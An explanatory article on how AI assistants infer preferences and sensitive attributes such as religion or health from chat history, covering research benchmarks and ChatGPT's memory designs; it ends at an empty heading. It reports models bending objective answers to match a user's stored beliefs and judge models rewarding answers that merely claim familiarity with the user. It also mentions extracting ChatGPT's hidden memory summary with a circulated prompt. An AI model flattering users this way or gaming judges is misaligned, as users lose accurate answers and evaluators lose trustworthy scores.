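# Inferring user preferences from conversation history and the privacy risks involved

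## What an assistant can learn from a conversation

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini use conversation history to adapt their answers to each user. This history consists of the messages the user and the assistant have exchanged, across all sessions still available to the assistant. An assistant can use these messages to infer preferences, meaning what the user wants from answers or choices. The same messages can also reveal the user's health, faith, income or identity, including details the user never typed.

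A user might ask an assistant to make a draft email friendlier without making it longer. The draft thanks a colleague for an invitation to dinner on Friday, mentions that the writer avoids pork and wine, and asks whether the group could eat before eight. The assistant can learn that the user likes a warm, short style, at least with colleagues, and avoids pork and wine. It can only guess at the reasons behind the dinner requests. The user may be Muslim, have gout, or be a recovering alcoholic who also dislikes pork. The early hour could mean a small child at home, a medicine to take with food, or a long train ride.

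*PERSONAMEM-V2* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), a set of simulated conversations for testing personalization, uses nearly the same case, in which a request to polish an email reveals the sender's dining habits. People often make such requests. A post on the blog forklightning about a 2025 study of ChatGPT use reports that 10.6% of messages are requests for edits or criticism of text the user supplies, and another 4.5% are requests for translation.

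### What the model has to work with

An assistant is built around a language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. During training, its developer adjusts the model's many internal values, called weights, until it predicts a huge collection of text well. As a by-product, the weights come to hold general knowledge. *Parametric memory and context*, a teaching page from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, calls this knowledge "parametric memory". It may include the fact that many Muslims avoid pork and that doctors advise people with gout to drink less alcohol, but it includes nothing about Friday's dinner.

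Details of the dinner have to reach the model through the context window, which holds all the text the model can draw on while it produces a reply, including the reply itself. Anthropic's *Context windows* likens the window to a "working memory", separate from the training data. Teaching material from the University of New Mexico gives a range of sizes from a few thousand tokens to over a million, a token being roughly three quarters of an English word. The user's latest message shares this space with the provider's standing instructions, earlier turns of the conversation, any documents and any stored notes about the user.

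Chatting does not change the model's weights, so a new session has no trace of an earlier one unless the assistant's software puts stored text into the context window. In these products, "memory" means that stored text. Loomba and Leong (2026), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat*, an article for the law firm ZwillGen, write that an AI system that remembers someone is "designed to read selected notes". The provider keeps these notes on its computers as ordinary text, and people other than the user may be able to read, copy or demand them.

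### Preferences, attributes and inferences

Users state some preferences ("I am vegetarian") and imply others through what they do. InternetUA's *ChatGPT складає психологічний профіль кожного користувача* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on research into ChatGPT's memory, describes a user who asked for bands similar to Nirvana, after which ChatGPT saved a note that the user likes Nirvana. That inference is probably right, but the user had not said so and could have been making a playlist for somebody else.

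Values are more fundamental than preferences. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sorted 2,050 notes that ChatGPT had saved about its users into categories borrowed from psychology. It placed preferences, aspirations and goals under "desires", and a person's picture of reality and their values under "beliefs". The difference matters in practice because people can share a preference for different reasons. One person may ask for vegetarian recipes because they object to killing animals, and another because meat is expensive. An assistant that has recorded only the preference can suggest recipes to both, but it can't tell which of them may also object to leather shoes.

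A personal attribute is a fact about a person, such as age, location or occupation. It is sensitive when exposure can do particular harm, as with a health condition, a religion or financial distress. People's preferences often reveal their attributes. In *When Disability Disclosure Travels*, Taheri, Carrington and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 disabled adults in the United States about what they tell assistants. When asked whether they had told an assistant about their disability, six first described an instruction rather than a diagnosis. One blind participant mentions using a screen reader, or asks for answers without stray asterisks, and thinks this "doesn't really tell the AI much about me personally". But a request to suit a screen reader is a far stronger sign of blindness than a dislike of pork is of any religion.

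A user can reveal a sensitive attribute by naming it ("I'm blind"), which is direct disclosure, or by giving cues from which a reader can work it out, which is inferential leakage. Working it out is called attribute inference. Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, describe this process as two hops. Software first extracts facts the user supplied, then derives conclusions the user did not supply. In their example, Alice wants help with an email asking her manager for sick leave. She has not described her role at work, her relationship with the manager or her health, but a model can plausibly guess all three from general knowledge about offices. In a sample output, their software infers from a user's offer to send a client handoff the same evening that she may feel work pressure while sick, with 78% confidence.

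Users can reread what they typed, but they have no comparable way to check what an assistant could infer from it. In the study by Taheri and colleagues, another participant, who runs transcripts about blindness through ChatGPT, could only guess that "it picked up on it from all my content".

### Why a few messages are weak evidence

How far a cue should move a guess depends on the base rate, which is how common an attribute is in the population. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of users follow a religious rule against pork and alcohol and that 90% of them would mention it in the dinner email. Suppose too that 4% of everyone else would mention avoiding both, for reasons of health or taste. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, then gives the chance that the writer follows the religious rule:

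(0.05 × 0.90) / (0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.04) ≈ 0.54

The first cue leaves the chance that the user follows the rule close to 50%, even though it looked like strong evidence. Suppose the same user asks for a timetable of daily prayers weeks later, and that this request is ten times as likely from someone who follows the rule as from someone who doesn't. If the two cues are independent, the chance rises to about 92%. A long history can therefore settle the question even when each message is weak evidence.

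An assistant can infer the wrong preferences from a conversation because the text often isn't about the user. People paste in other people's emails, write fiction and try out hypothetical cases. One participant interviewed by Taheri and colleagues researches topics for clients, and found that the assistant had recorded the participant as working for organizations connected to the clients. Jiang and colleagues included other people's preferences in their simulated conversation histories. The OpenAI models they tested in 2025, up to GPT-5, handled the user's own preferences correctly 42.1% of the time, but only 17.5% when they had to tell another person's preferences from the user's.

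Base rates also mislead an assistant about people who are unlike their group. In the same tests, accuracy was 48.9% for preferences that fit a stereotype of the user and 33.0% for those that contradicted one. Newer models may well score higher on both, but the gap is more informative than the scores because it suggests that the models were partly guessing from the type of person rather than from what the person had written. Preferences also change. Jiang and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for vegetarian recipes and later, after taking up a fitness routine, wants high-protein meals.

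### From likes to dialogue

Companies drew conclusions about people from clicks and purchases long before assistants existed. *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel, 2013) is the best-known academic demonstration. It used data from 58,466 American volunteers who shared their Facebook Likes (the pages and posts on which they had clicked "Like"), profile details and personality test results. The researchers arranged the data as a table of users against Likes, reduced it to at most 100 dimensions, and fitted regression models that predicted each attribute from a user's position on those dimensions.

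The models separated Black from white Americans with an area under the curve (AUC) of 95%, gay from heterosexual men with 88%, Democrats from Republicans with 85% and Christians from Muslims with 82%. AUC measures how often a model can tell which is which when given one random person from each group, though readers often mistake it for the share of people labelled correctly. How reliably a model can label a single person also depends on how common the trait is. Only 4.3% of the men in the data were counted as gay, so a rule that called every man heterosexual would have been right about 96% of the time without identifying any gay men.

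The finding that has held up best is that popular, seemingly neutral Likes, such as Britney Spears, can be used to predict whether a user is gay. Fewer than 5% of the users labelled gay had Likes for explicitly gay groups, so avoiding such obvious disclosures would not have protected them. Personality was harder to predict. *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits* cites two later meta-analyses that found a moderate correlation, roughly 0.3 to 0.4, between digital traces and personality traits.

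Kosinski and colleagues needed data from thousands of people with known attributes before they could predict anyone else's. A language model already has general knowledge, so it can attempt the inference from one person's text alone, though how often it succeeds has to be measured. The text is also richer than a list of Likes. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) studied conversation histories that 300 users had obtained under European data protection law and donated. The average participant had 461 conversations over 714 days. Health was the most common topic, and 35% of conversations contained personal data. The researchers required at least 100 conversations from each participant, so the sample consisted of committed users, and the labels came from a model that agreed with human judges 79% of the time.

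Other counts are also high, though the units differ. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) reports that 34.5% of 1.24 million user messages contain personal information. In *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026), an automatic classifier found explicit personal health information in 21.31% of 179,057 conversations.

A message often gives the reason for a preference, whereas a Like shows only that somebody pressed a button. Dash and colleagues quote a saved note about a user's fear of failure over major career decisions, which no shopping record would show so directly. The assistant also helps produce the evidence, whereas a department store records purchases without asking the customer anything. Karnam and colleagues found that in 18.3% of turns the user followed a direction ChatGPT had proposed, for instance by answering its question.

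### The same fact in the right and the wrong place

Not every inference is a privacy violation. A user with gout may be glad if an assistant leaves beer off a menu. One way to distinguish welcome uses of such inferences from harmful ones is contextual integrity, which the information scientist Helen Nissenbaum set out in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004). It treats privacy as information flowing according to the norms of the setting in which someone shared it.

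When a patient tells a doctor about their epilepsy, the doctor needs the fact to choose a treatment and keeps it in confidence, so the flow of information is proper. If the clinic passes the same fact to a company where the patient has applied for a job, the flow is improper, even though the fact is still true and the patient had already told someone. *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) describes the norms for such flows with five parameters: the subject, the sender, the recipient, the type of information and the transmission principle (the condition under which the information moves). When the clinic tells the company, the recipient changes and the information is no longer kept in confidence. The patient may lose the job, and patients who fear such leaks may lie to their doctors or stay away. Doctors are not entitled to every fact about a patient either.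 *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)* (Zimmer, 2005) points out that a patient's physical condition belongs in a medical consultation but their salary does not.

Inference is difficult for the theory to handle, because nobody may ever have disclosed the sensitive fact. Nissenbaum discusses the American retailer Target, which used purchase records to identify pregnant customers. She argues that the norms for pregnancy apply to knowledge of a pregnancy however the company obtained it, and that the norms for shopping data do not carry over. This rejects the usual defence that a company holding data legitimately may reason from it as it likes. She also suggests that purchase data might deserve stricter limits because of what it can reveal. Her argument is persuasive for pregnancy, where the norms are old, but the norms for assistants are still unsettled, and she concedes that many new practices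 have no clear precedent.

In interviews by Taheri and colleagues, how much participants told an assistant varied with how they thought of it. Six of the 12 thought of it as a helper that does not judge, and told it things more freely than they told people. Three thought of the company behind it, and told it less than they would tell a person they trusted. Memory can also carry information between settings that a user wants to keep separate. When one person was planning dinner with a friend, the assistant replied that the restaurant did not fit the person's diet, a subject they had deliberately kept to a separate persona in the same assistant.

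Since so much turns on the recipient, it helps to set out who may learn something from the dinner email and the history around it:

- The provider runs the assistant, receives every message and holds the memory.
- People and businesses that receive the assistant's messages see whatever it includes. An assistant that books the restaurant might pass on the food restrictions, which the kitchen needs, together with a guess at the reason, which it does not.
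- Advertisers can gain from conversations in two ways. OpenAI has introduced advertisements that draw on the context of a conversation, as Monteiro and colleagues note. Tracking code on chatbot websites is the other route: Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues (2026), in *Penny for Your Prompts*, examined 42 platforms and found that 21 leaked conversation titles to outside trackers and nine leaked the user's exact words.
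- Courts can obtain chats through legal proceedings, and employers through workplace tools, according to Tech Times UK's *AI Chatbots Know Your Secrets* (2026). A user who makes a conversation public opens it to everyone else.
- Thieves who take over an account, or break into a company that holds the messages, get whatever it has kept.

Anyone on this list who obtains the messages can analyze them with a language model, even if the assistant's own notes have been deleted.

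## How an assistant infers preferences from past conversations

An assistant can conclude that a user is vegetarian even if the user never writes the word. The user might ask for a lentil curry, then for restaurants with good meatless dishes, then for something to use instead of gelatin. Meat eaters make all of these requests too, so no single one proves the user is vegetarian, but together they make it likely.

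### From three requests to a diet and a religion

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of users are vegetarian and that each request is four times as likely to come from a vegetarian as from anyone else. Bayes' theorem is easiest to apply to odds, meaning the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false. The odds start at 1 to 9, and each request multiplies them by four:

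(1/9) × 4 × 4 × 4 ≈ 7.1, which is a probability of 7.1 / (7.1 + 1) ≈ 88%

Now suppose that 2% of users follow a certain religion, that 60% of its followers are vegetarian, and that the religion affects the three requests only through diet. Followers then make up 12% of vegetarians (0.02 × 0.60 / 0.10) and about 0.9% of everyone else (0.02 × 0.40 / 0.90). After three requests, the chance that the user follows the religion is:

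(0.88 × 0.12) + (0.12 × 0.009) ≈ 0.11

| Requests seen | Chance the user is vegetarian | Chance the user follows the religion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 2% |
| 1 | 31% | 4% |
| 2 | 64% | 8% |
| 3 | 88% | 11% |

To suggest a recipe, an assistant needs only the middle column, but anyone with the same three messages can work out the right-hand one.

Food requests alone can never raise the probability that the user follows the religion above 12%, because 12% of vegetarians follow it. A different kind of cue, such as the request for a prayer timetable in the dinner-email example, could raise the probability much higher.

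Multiplying the odds is right only if the cues are independent among people with the same diet. A user who asks about the same lentil curry three times because the first two attempts burned has supplied only one cue. Language models don't normally do this calculation. The methods below differ mainly in what text the model receives and whether any software tracks the odds.

### Reading the history or searching it

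The simplest method is to put the whole conversation history into the context window and let the model find the relevant parts. Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Natural Personalization*, tested how well this works over long histories. They created 100 fictional users with 1,300 preferences and wrote conversations that revealed the preferences in four ways, from a plain statement to hints scattered over several sessions. In one example, a user joins a flash mob, finds it more fun than any gym session, and later asks how to stay active. A good answer would suggest community dance events rather than a weightlifting schedule.

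The answers got worse both as the hints became less explicit and as the researchers padded the history with unrelated conversation, from about 2,000 tokens to 142,000. At the same total length, answers were worse when most of the padding came after the hints instead of among them. The declines were clearest for OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini. Some of the other models made little use of preferences in any condition, so their answers had less room to get worse.

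The hints were clear enough to interpret. In a test by Guo and colleagues, people who saw only the relevant excerpt followed by a multiple-choice question answered 96% to 98% correctly, and the small model Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did about as well. The hard part was noticing, unprompted, that an old conversation was relevant to a new question. At 142,000 tokens, adding one sentence that told the model to recall the user's preferences helped the GPT-5 models about as much as more elaborate methods did.

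In *PERSONAMEM-V2*, Jiang and colleagues seem to disagree with Guo and colleagues about the effect of length. Cutting their histories from 128,000 tokens to 32,000 brought no significant gain, and they concluded that models struggle to interpret cues rather than to handle long text. The difference may come from the padding. Jiang and colleagues used code debugging and mathematics problems, which a model can easily ignore when someone asks about dinner. Guo and colleagues used everyday requests and small talk, which look much more like evidence about a person.

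A second method is retrieval, in which software searches the history and gives the model the passages that seem relevant. Typically, a separate model turns each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists, and the software picks the passages whose lists are closest to that of the user's question. Guo and colleagues placed the five closest exchanges just before the question, in addition to the full history. This helped most once the history was too long for a model to search well unaided, which happened at 142,000 tokens for two weaker models and at 247,000 for the GPT-5 models.

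Retrieval can miss evidence that doesn't resemble the question. For example, when a user asks what to bring to a barbecue, the assistant may miss the user's old message about gelatin. *Evoking User Memory* (2026) describes a method that searches more or less deeply depending on how uncertain the matches are. On collections of 32,000, 128,000 and a million tokens, it was more accurate overall than either simpler retrieval or reading everything.

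Software can also summarize sessions before anyone asks a question. Guo and colleagues compared plain retrieval with Mem0, a program that builds such summaries, and rated the answers from 1 to 5 on recognition of the user's preferences. For directly stated preferences, retrieval scored 4.45 and Mem0 scored 4.48. For preferences hinted at across several sessions, retrieval scored 3.70 and Mem0 scored 4.29. This supplementary experiment was small and used one answering model, but the result makes sense because no single passage contains a scattered preference.

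### Rewriting a compact memory

Jiang and colleagues went further and discarded the history altogether after summarizing it. Their method splits the history into chunks and has the model rewrite one short memory after reading each chunk:

M_i = f(C_i, M_(i−1))

Here C_i is the current chunk, M_(i−1) is the memory so far, f is the language model and M_i is the new memory. In the experiments, a chunk had at most 5,000 tokens and the memory at most 2,048, so the model processed a 32,000-token history in eight updates. To answer a question, the same model then read only the final memory and the question.

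In the vegetarian example, the memory might first record a lentil curry, then a habit of ordering meatless dishes, and finally a vegetarian diet. By then, the model can no longer see the original requests. If the user was cooking for a vegetarian partner and the model missed this, it has nothing to check the memory against in later updates. The model also has to decide what to keep before it knows what the user will ask.

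A user can read and correct a short memory written in plain language. A sample published by Jiang and colleagues records that a user likes spring walks but avoids flower-heavy places because of "a mild seasonal pollen allergy". Knowing about the allergy lets the assistant apply the preference to picnics too, but recording it puts a health condition in the notes.

The method may work less well over years of use. In *PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a successor with histories of about 400,000 tokens, models that repeatedly compressed their own notes tended to lose information from the middle of the history.

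### Testing rival explanations and asking

A note that says "vegetarian" leaves out the 12% chance that the user is not. Shen, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *HyperTrace*, describe software that keeps several explanations of a user's behaviour and gives each a weight. It works from choices between alternative answers. At each choice, a language model estimates how much each answer would appeal to someone who fitted each explanation, and a formula turns these estimates into the probability of the choice the user made. The software then updates the weights:

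new weight of explanation k ∝ old weight of k × P(user's choice | explanation k)

The sign ∝ means "in proportion to", and the software rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. Suppose two explanations, "wants short answers" and "wants worked examples", start with equal weights of 0.5. The user then picks a long answer with an example. If a person who wants short answers would pick it 20% of the time, and a person who wants worked examples 80%, the weights become 0.2 and 0.8. The calculation is the same as for the three food requests, but the probabilities here are rough estimates from a language model, so the weights are more reliable for ranking explanations than for measuring how likely each one is.

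HyperTrace tracks five possible explanations of the user's choices during a session. It drops weak ones, merges near-duplicates and adds new ones so that it doesn't settle on one too soon. When the session ends, it stores the result with a topic label, because someone who wants terse answers about code may want longer ones about a family quarrel. A session counts for more if it contained many useful choices and they clearly favoured one explanation.

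Shen and colleagues tested HyperTrace on 50 users from PRISM, a collection of real people's choices between model answers. After 20 turns, it predicted the user's choice 61.4% of the time, compared with 54.4% for the best alternative, a running list of up to ten notes. HyperTrace skipped about half of the turns, mostly greetings and other exchanges that revealed little about lasting preferences. When the researchers made it learn from every turn, accuracy fell to 50.5%, so skipping uninformative turns affected accuracy more than using HyperTrace instead of the list. The main limitation is that ordinary conversations seldom offer users a choice of answers, and HyperTrace can't yet learn from a complaint or a change of subject.

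An assistant can also ask users about their preferences. In *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (Tsaknakis, Song and colleagues, 2025), a simulated user with hidden preferences requests help, and the assistant can ask questions one at a time before giving its final answer. In one example, a user who avoids spicy food wants restaurant recommendations in Mumbai. GPT-4o-mini asks about cuisine, then the style of restaurant, then dietary restrictions, and learns that the user avoids spicy food from this third question. Qwen2.5-7B responds to the user's interest in Indian food by asking about the regions of India, the dishes of Maharashtra and local festivals, and asks about dietary restrictions only in its fifth question.

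Across tasks, topics and models, success ranged from 32% to 98%, and it generally fell as users had more hidden preferences. The four assistants were small, outdated models, and the simulated users always answered truthfully. Asking has one clear advantage for privacy because the user knows what the assistant is trying to learn and can decline to answer. However, a broad question about dietary restrictions may lead the user to reveal their religion or an illness when the assistant only needed to know that they don't want spicy food.

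### Training a model to personalize

Developers can also train a model to draw better inferences. In reinforcement learning, the model tries a task repeatedly, and a program adjusts its weights to make the more successful attempts more likely. To train a model this way for personalization, Jiang and colleagues needed many questions with known correct answers. They had GPT-5 generate 1,000 personas with over 20,000 preferences and hide the preferences in ordinary tasks such as translation and email. GPT-5 also wrote the test questions, and automatic filters discarded about 70% of them, including those a model could answer without the conversation history.

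They then trained Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion weights, on 18,000 of these questions. After initial training on examples, the model made eight attempts at each question, and training reinforced the attempts that did better than the others. In the compact-memory version, the reward for a good final answer also applied to every memory update that led to it, so the model could learn to record facts that later proved useful.

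Four-fifths of the training questions were multiple choice, which a program can mark reliably. The rest were open-ended, and three copies of GPT-5 marked the answers. Training on multiple choice alone made open-ended answers much worse, and training on open-ended questions alone made both kinds worse, perhaps because GPT-5's marks were less consistent.

According to the headline figures, the frontier models of the time, all from OpenAI, answered 37% to 48% of the questions correctly. Guessing would have scored 25% on the multiple-choice questions. The trained Qwen model scored 53.8% on those questions when it read the whole history and 55.2% when it used only its 2,000-token memory. GPT-5-Chat scored 45.6%.

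The comparison favours the small model, because it was trained on thousands of questions from the same generator and GPT-5-Chat was not. The result shows that training can improve this skill and that a short memory need not reduce accuracy at this length. It is weaker evidence that the small model would infer real people's preferences better than GPT-5-Chat.

### How well the models of 2026 do

Newer models score much higher on some tests. In *PERMA* (2026), three Chinese models from early 2026 read histories of about 34,000 tokens and correctly answered 80% to 88% of multiple-choice questions about users' preferences, with Kimi-K2.5 scoring highest.

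However, multiple-choice scores can overstate how well a model infers preferences. Guo and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite their four-option questions without conversation history, and it got 56.3% right. For a user who dislikes gyms, for example, three options may describe gym routines and the fourth a dance event, so the model can pick the odd one out. When the researchers turned the same material into yes-or-no questions, the model scored 54.6%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

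*JARVIS-Bench* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), the broadest test of recent models, uses real people's daily records instead of chats. Forty-two people logged their meals, work, shopping and other activities for 28 to 44 days and answered 100 multiple-choice questions about their preferences. Then 54 models tried to predict their answers. About half the events in each record were synthetic, written to fill gaps between the real ones, and leaving them out lowered four models' scores by 2 to 11 points.

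With no information about the person, the models averaged 34.8%, compared with 25% for random guessing, presumably because some answers are more popular. The full log, which covered a month of the person's life, raised the average by about 12 points to 47.2%, and the best model reached 55.0%. Adding a profile of the person contributed another 3.5 points.

In the condition with the most information, the models also received a deliberately vague summary of the person's survey answers. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then reached 73.2% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 reached 70.0%. Newer versions usually did better, but Claude Opus fell from 64.5% in version 4.5 to 59.9% in version 4.8 under the same condition, before reaching 69.5% in version 5.5. Three-quarters of the participants lived in the United States, so the figures may not hold elsewhere.

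Models also have trouble carrying a preference from one part of life to another. Someone who buys cruelty-free cosmetics for ethical reasons may also want cruelty-free cleaning products. The models Guo and colleagues tested did worse on such extensions than on the original preferences. In JARVIS-Bench, three versions of GPT-5 scored between 11 and 14 points lower on leisure questions without the entertainment entries, even though they could still read about the person's meals, work and shopping.

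### When another model marks the answers

Free-form answers have no single correct wording, so researchers often have a language model judge them. These judgments can be badly wrong. In *APM*, Spohn, Girrbach and Akata (2026) told Qwen-3.5-27B to write as if it knew the user well, but gave it no information about the user. A judge model's average score for personalization rose from 1.90 to 8.89 out of 10, while its score for overall quality fell from 8.06 to 6.46.

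The effect shrank but did not disappear when the judge had a description of the user to compare with the answer. With a written persona, the score still rose from 0.81 to 1.78. General quality also skewed the judge's scores. A much smaller Qwen model scored 16% to 30% lower on personalization than the 27-billion-parameter one, although neither had any information about the user.

APM, short for Arbitrary Preference Mappings, is their remedy. Each simulated user writes in a certain manner, such as enthusiastically, and prefers a certain style of answer, such as a persuasive one. A hidden table C links the two:

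p = C × a

The list a describes how the user writes, and p describes what the user prefers. The researchers randomly fill in the table linking the two for each run. Enthusiastic writers may prefer persuasive answers in one run and dislike them in the next, so stereotypes about enthusiastic people don't help. Each answer style is also equally likely to gain or lose points. A judge's bias toward long answers, for example, therefore cancels out on average, and a model that ignores the user's history has an expected score of zero.

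The best method Spohn and colleagues tested trains a small program to predict the preferred style from the user's messages and passes that style to the main model as an instruction. With two earlier conversations per user, it improved the answers for 1.79 users for every user whose answers it made worse. With four conversations, the ratio was 2.21. Telling the model the right style gave a ratio of 2.88, so most of the remaining error came from inferring the style. Retrieving examples from similar users gave about 1.17. The users were simulated, but the results show that models can learn preferences from behaviour when stereotypes don't help.

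Personalizing had a side effect. On a test of bias about age, the best method lowered the larger model's accuracy from 92.9% to 78.8%.

A judge can also follow its instructions and still reward something users dislike. Guo and colleagues found that their judge's scores correlated closely with those of human markers (0.88), but part of their marking scheme gives high scores to answers that mention the user's preference. In *PersonaMem-v3*, Jiang and colleagues count a remark such as "I know you like X" as a failure because it can feel creepy. The two schemes could therefore lead to opposite verdicts on the same reply.

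### Where inference goes wrong

Models make some errors because they rely on stereotypes. In 2025 tests, Jiang and colleagues found that models were most accurate on preferences that fitted a stereotype, less accurate on preferences unrelated to stereotypes (41.6%), and least accurate on preferences that contradicted one. Models that guess a user's age or occupation rely on stereotypes in a similar way.

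Accuracy was also lower for preferences that had changed (35.4%) than for stable ones (40.1%), though results for the changed ones varied widely. A method that simply adds up evidence can be slow to reflect a change. In the vegetarian example, two requests that are each four times as likely from a meat eater lower the chance that the user is vegetarian only from 88% to 31%, even if the user gave up vegetarianism last week and both requests came yesterday. Software needs to give recent messages more weight or detect when an old preference no longer holds.

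*PersonaMem-v3* requires different amounts of evidence for different claims about a user. Its simulated users are based on over a million social media events, most of them posts that someone scrolled past. A skipped post may mean dislike, or only that the person was interrupted, so a single skip never counts. A clear action such as a like or a comment adds one point for a preference, and a weaker signal such as a long look adds half a point. A lasting preference needs 20 points from clear actions or 50 from weaker signals, while a short-term interest, such as a trip, needs only three. The thresholds come from trial and error on this social media data, so an assistant would need different ones for conversations.

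The same software also looked for hidden motives behind the preferences, including health anxiety, financial stress and ongoing use of a particular medicine. The stated purpose was to test whether assistants handle such knowledge tactfully, but the exercise also shows that inferring sensitive attributes from a list of interests takes little extra work.

Text about other people caused the largest errors. The models scored 17.5% on distinguishing someone else's preferences from the user's, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, which suggests that the other person's preference often led them to a wrong answer. Results varied widely, but a method that treats every pasted email as evidence about the user will keep making this mistake.

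A request to forget a preference may not remove everything that reveals it. One simulated user asked the assistant not to remember an interest in African literary classics. HyperTrace recorded the restriction correctly, but it also recorded from the same exchange that the user liked discussions of postcolonial literature, and that preference ended up in the user's profile. In the vegetarian example, deleting the word "vegetarian" would do little to hide the preference if the assistant kept the mentions of lentil curry and gelatin.

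An inference can also be correct and still make an answer worse. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models short lists of facts about a user, followed by a question. In 200 cases, some of the facts were irrelevant to the question, and they distorted the median model's answer 53% of the time. In the worst cases, facts about education and formative experiences affected answers about health.

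In another 200 cases, the question called for an objective answer, but the memory contained the user's beliefs or identity. The median model changed its answer to suit the user in 97% of them. An assistant may therefore agree with a user who needs correcting if its memory records that user's strong professional opinion.

The researchers used a search program to find combinations of memories and questions that made models fail, and kept the ones that also made models outside the search fail. These percentages therefore show that such failures are easy to provoke in many models, but not how often they happen in everyday use.

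Pulipaka and colleagues also included 100 cases in which a good answer required the memory, so that a model could not appear safe by ignoring every memory about the user. GPT-5.2 had the lowest failure rates on irrelevant memories and flattery, while Claude Opus 4.5 was best at using helpful memories. Across the 18 models, avoiding those failures was only weakly related to using helpful memories well.

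## What deployed assistants remember and how users can change it

Researchers tested most of these methods on simulated users or small groups of volunteers. A company that sells memory as a feature has to maintain it for years and, in ChatGPT's case, for hundreds of millions of people. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Meta AI and Microsoft Copilot differ in where their memory comes from, which subjects the company tries to exclude, and how much of it users can find and remove.

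### ChatGPT's saved notes

ChatGPT's memory has gone through three designs. The first, from April 2024, was a list of short notes called "saved memories". According to *Dreaming*, OpenAI's announcement of the third design, ChatGPT wrote these notes only during a conversation and relied on strong cues, such as an instruction to remember a trip to Singapore in July. The model wrote a note by calling a small program named "bio", which stored the text for later sessions. Users could read every note and delete the ones they didn't want.

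The notes did not update automatically as time passed. If nobody deleted the note about Singapore, ChatGPT could still treat the trip as a future event in September. OpenAI compares the experience to talking to someone who took a few notes and forgot everything else.

### Summaries the user could not see

In April 2025, OpenAI let ChatGPT draw on past chats as well as the list. A background process, the first version of what the company calls "dreaming", selected what to carry forward from the chat history. Users no longer had to ask ChatGPT to remember something, and a fact mentioned in passing could affect later answers.

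In *I really don’t like ChatGPT’s new memory dossier* (2025), Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, describes the change from the user's side. He gave ChatGPT a photo of a dog and asked it to dress the dog in a pelican costume. The new picture included a large sign reading "Half Moon Bay". When Willison asked why, ChatGPT replied that he had previously mentioned being in that Californian town.

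Willison then used a prompt circulating among users to make ChatGPT print the text behind this. It printed a long summary in four parts, covering how the user likes to be answered, notable past topics, "helpful user insights" and technical data. The summary placed Willison in Half Moon Bay based on conversations about local elections, restaurants and pelicans. The technical data included the type of phone, local hour, account age and average message length. It also rated 30 of the last 121 messages as good interactions and nine as bad.

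A model can omit or invent parts of its instructions when it describes them, but Willison recognized most of the interests as accurate. Johann Rehberger's earlier investigation, which Willison cites, also concluded that ChatGPT kept a detailed summary and placed it in the context window at the start of each new chat.

Willison objected mainly to the loss of control. Users could see and delete each note in the list, but with the summary they could only switch the feature off or archive a conversation to stop it influencing others. In August 2025 OpenAI added a setting Willison had asked for, which confines memory to a single project.

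### Dreaming

The third design, which OpenAI began to release in June 2026, makes background synthesis the basis of memory rather than a supplement to the notes. Paying users in the United States got it first. OpenAI says it cut the computing needed to serve free users to about a fifth of what it had been, which made it practical to offer them the feature too.

ChatGPT can now draw on more material than before. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, saved memories, custom instructions (standing guidance that the user writes), files the user has stored, and content from connected apps such as Gmail. The exact sources depend on the user's plan and region. A fact from an email can therefore affect an answer even if the user never mentioned it to ChatGPT.

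ChatGPT keeps updating its summary of the user in the background, and OpenAI gives no fixed schedule for the updates. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* describes the summary as a prose profile under headings such as work, hobbies and travel, in place of separate bullet points.

The process also revises facts that have a date. After the trip, "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026". In OpenAI's example, a user asks for take-out that is still open tonight. ChatGPT suggests places open at 5 a.m. in Singapore when it uses the old memory, but with the updated one it starts from the user's home neighbourhood in California, which the user had not mentioned in the request.

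On a summary page, users can correct statements, add information and say which topics ChatGPT should bring up. Below some answers, a "Sources" list shows which chat, note, file or email contributed. Both the summary and the "Sources" list are incomplete. OpenAI calls the summary a "high-level view" and says it may omit details that are less relevant, unsuitable for the summary, or from sources it does not display individually. Willison's objection therefore still partly applies, because users can correct what the page shows but can't use it to confirm that ChatGPT has no record of something. Where OpenAI offers the option, users can also go back to the old list.

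### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI tested whether each design could recall a fact from an earlier chat, such as which camera the user owns, and follow a preference, for instance by suggesting vegetarian meals to a vegetarian. It also tested whether each design gave the right answer when time had passed.

The Decoder reports that ChatGPT's success rate at recall rose from 41.5% with the notes it used in 2024 to 67.9% in 2025 and 82.8% in 2026. For preferences, the rate rose from 31.4% in 2024 to 55.3% in 2025 and 71.3% in 2026, with the 2025 figure coming from Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*. On questions where time mattered, it rose from 52.2% in 2025 to 75.1% in 2026, so the newest system still failed about a quarter of them.

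These are OpenAI's own tests of usefulness, and they don't measure privacy. A system that stored every diagnosis a user mentioned would lose no points, and might gain some by recalling more. The tests also don't measure whether a model ignores memories that are irrelevant to the question, which Pulipaka and colleagues found models often failed to do.

### What the notes contained

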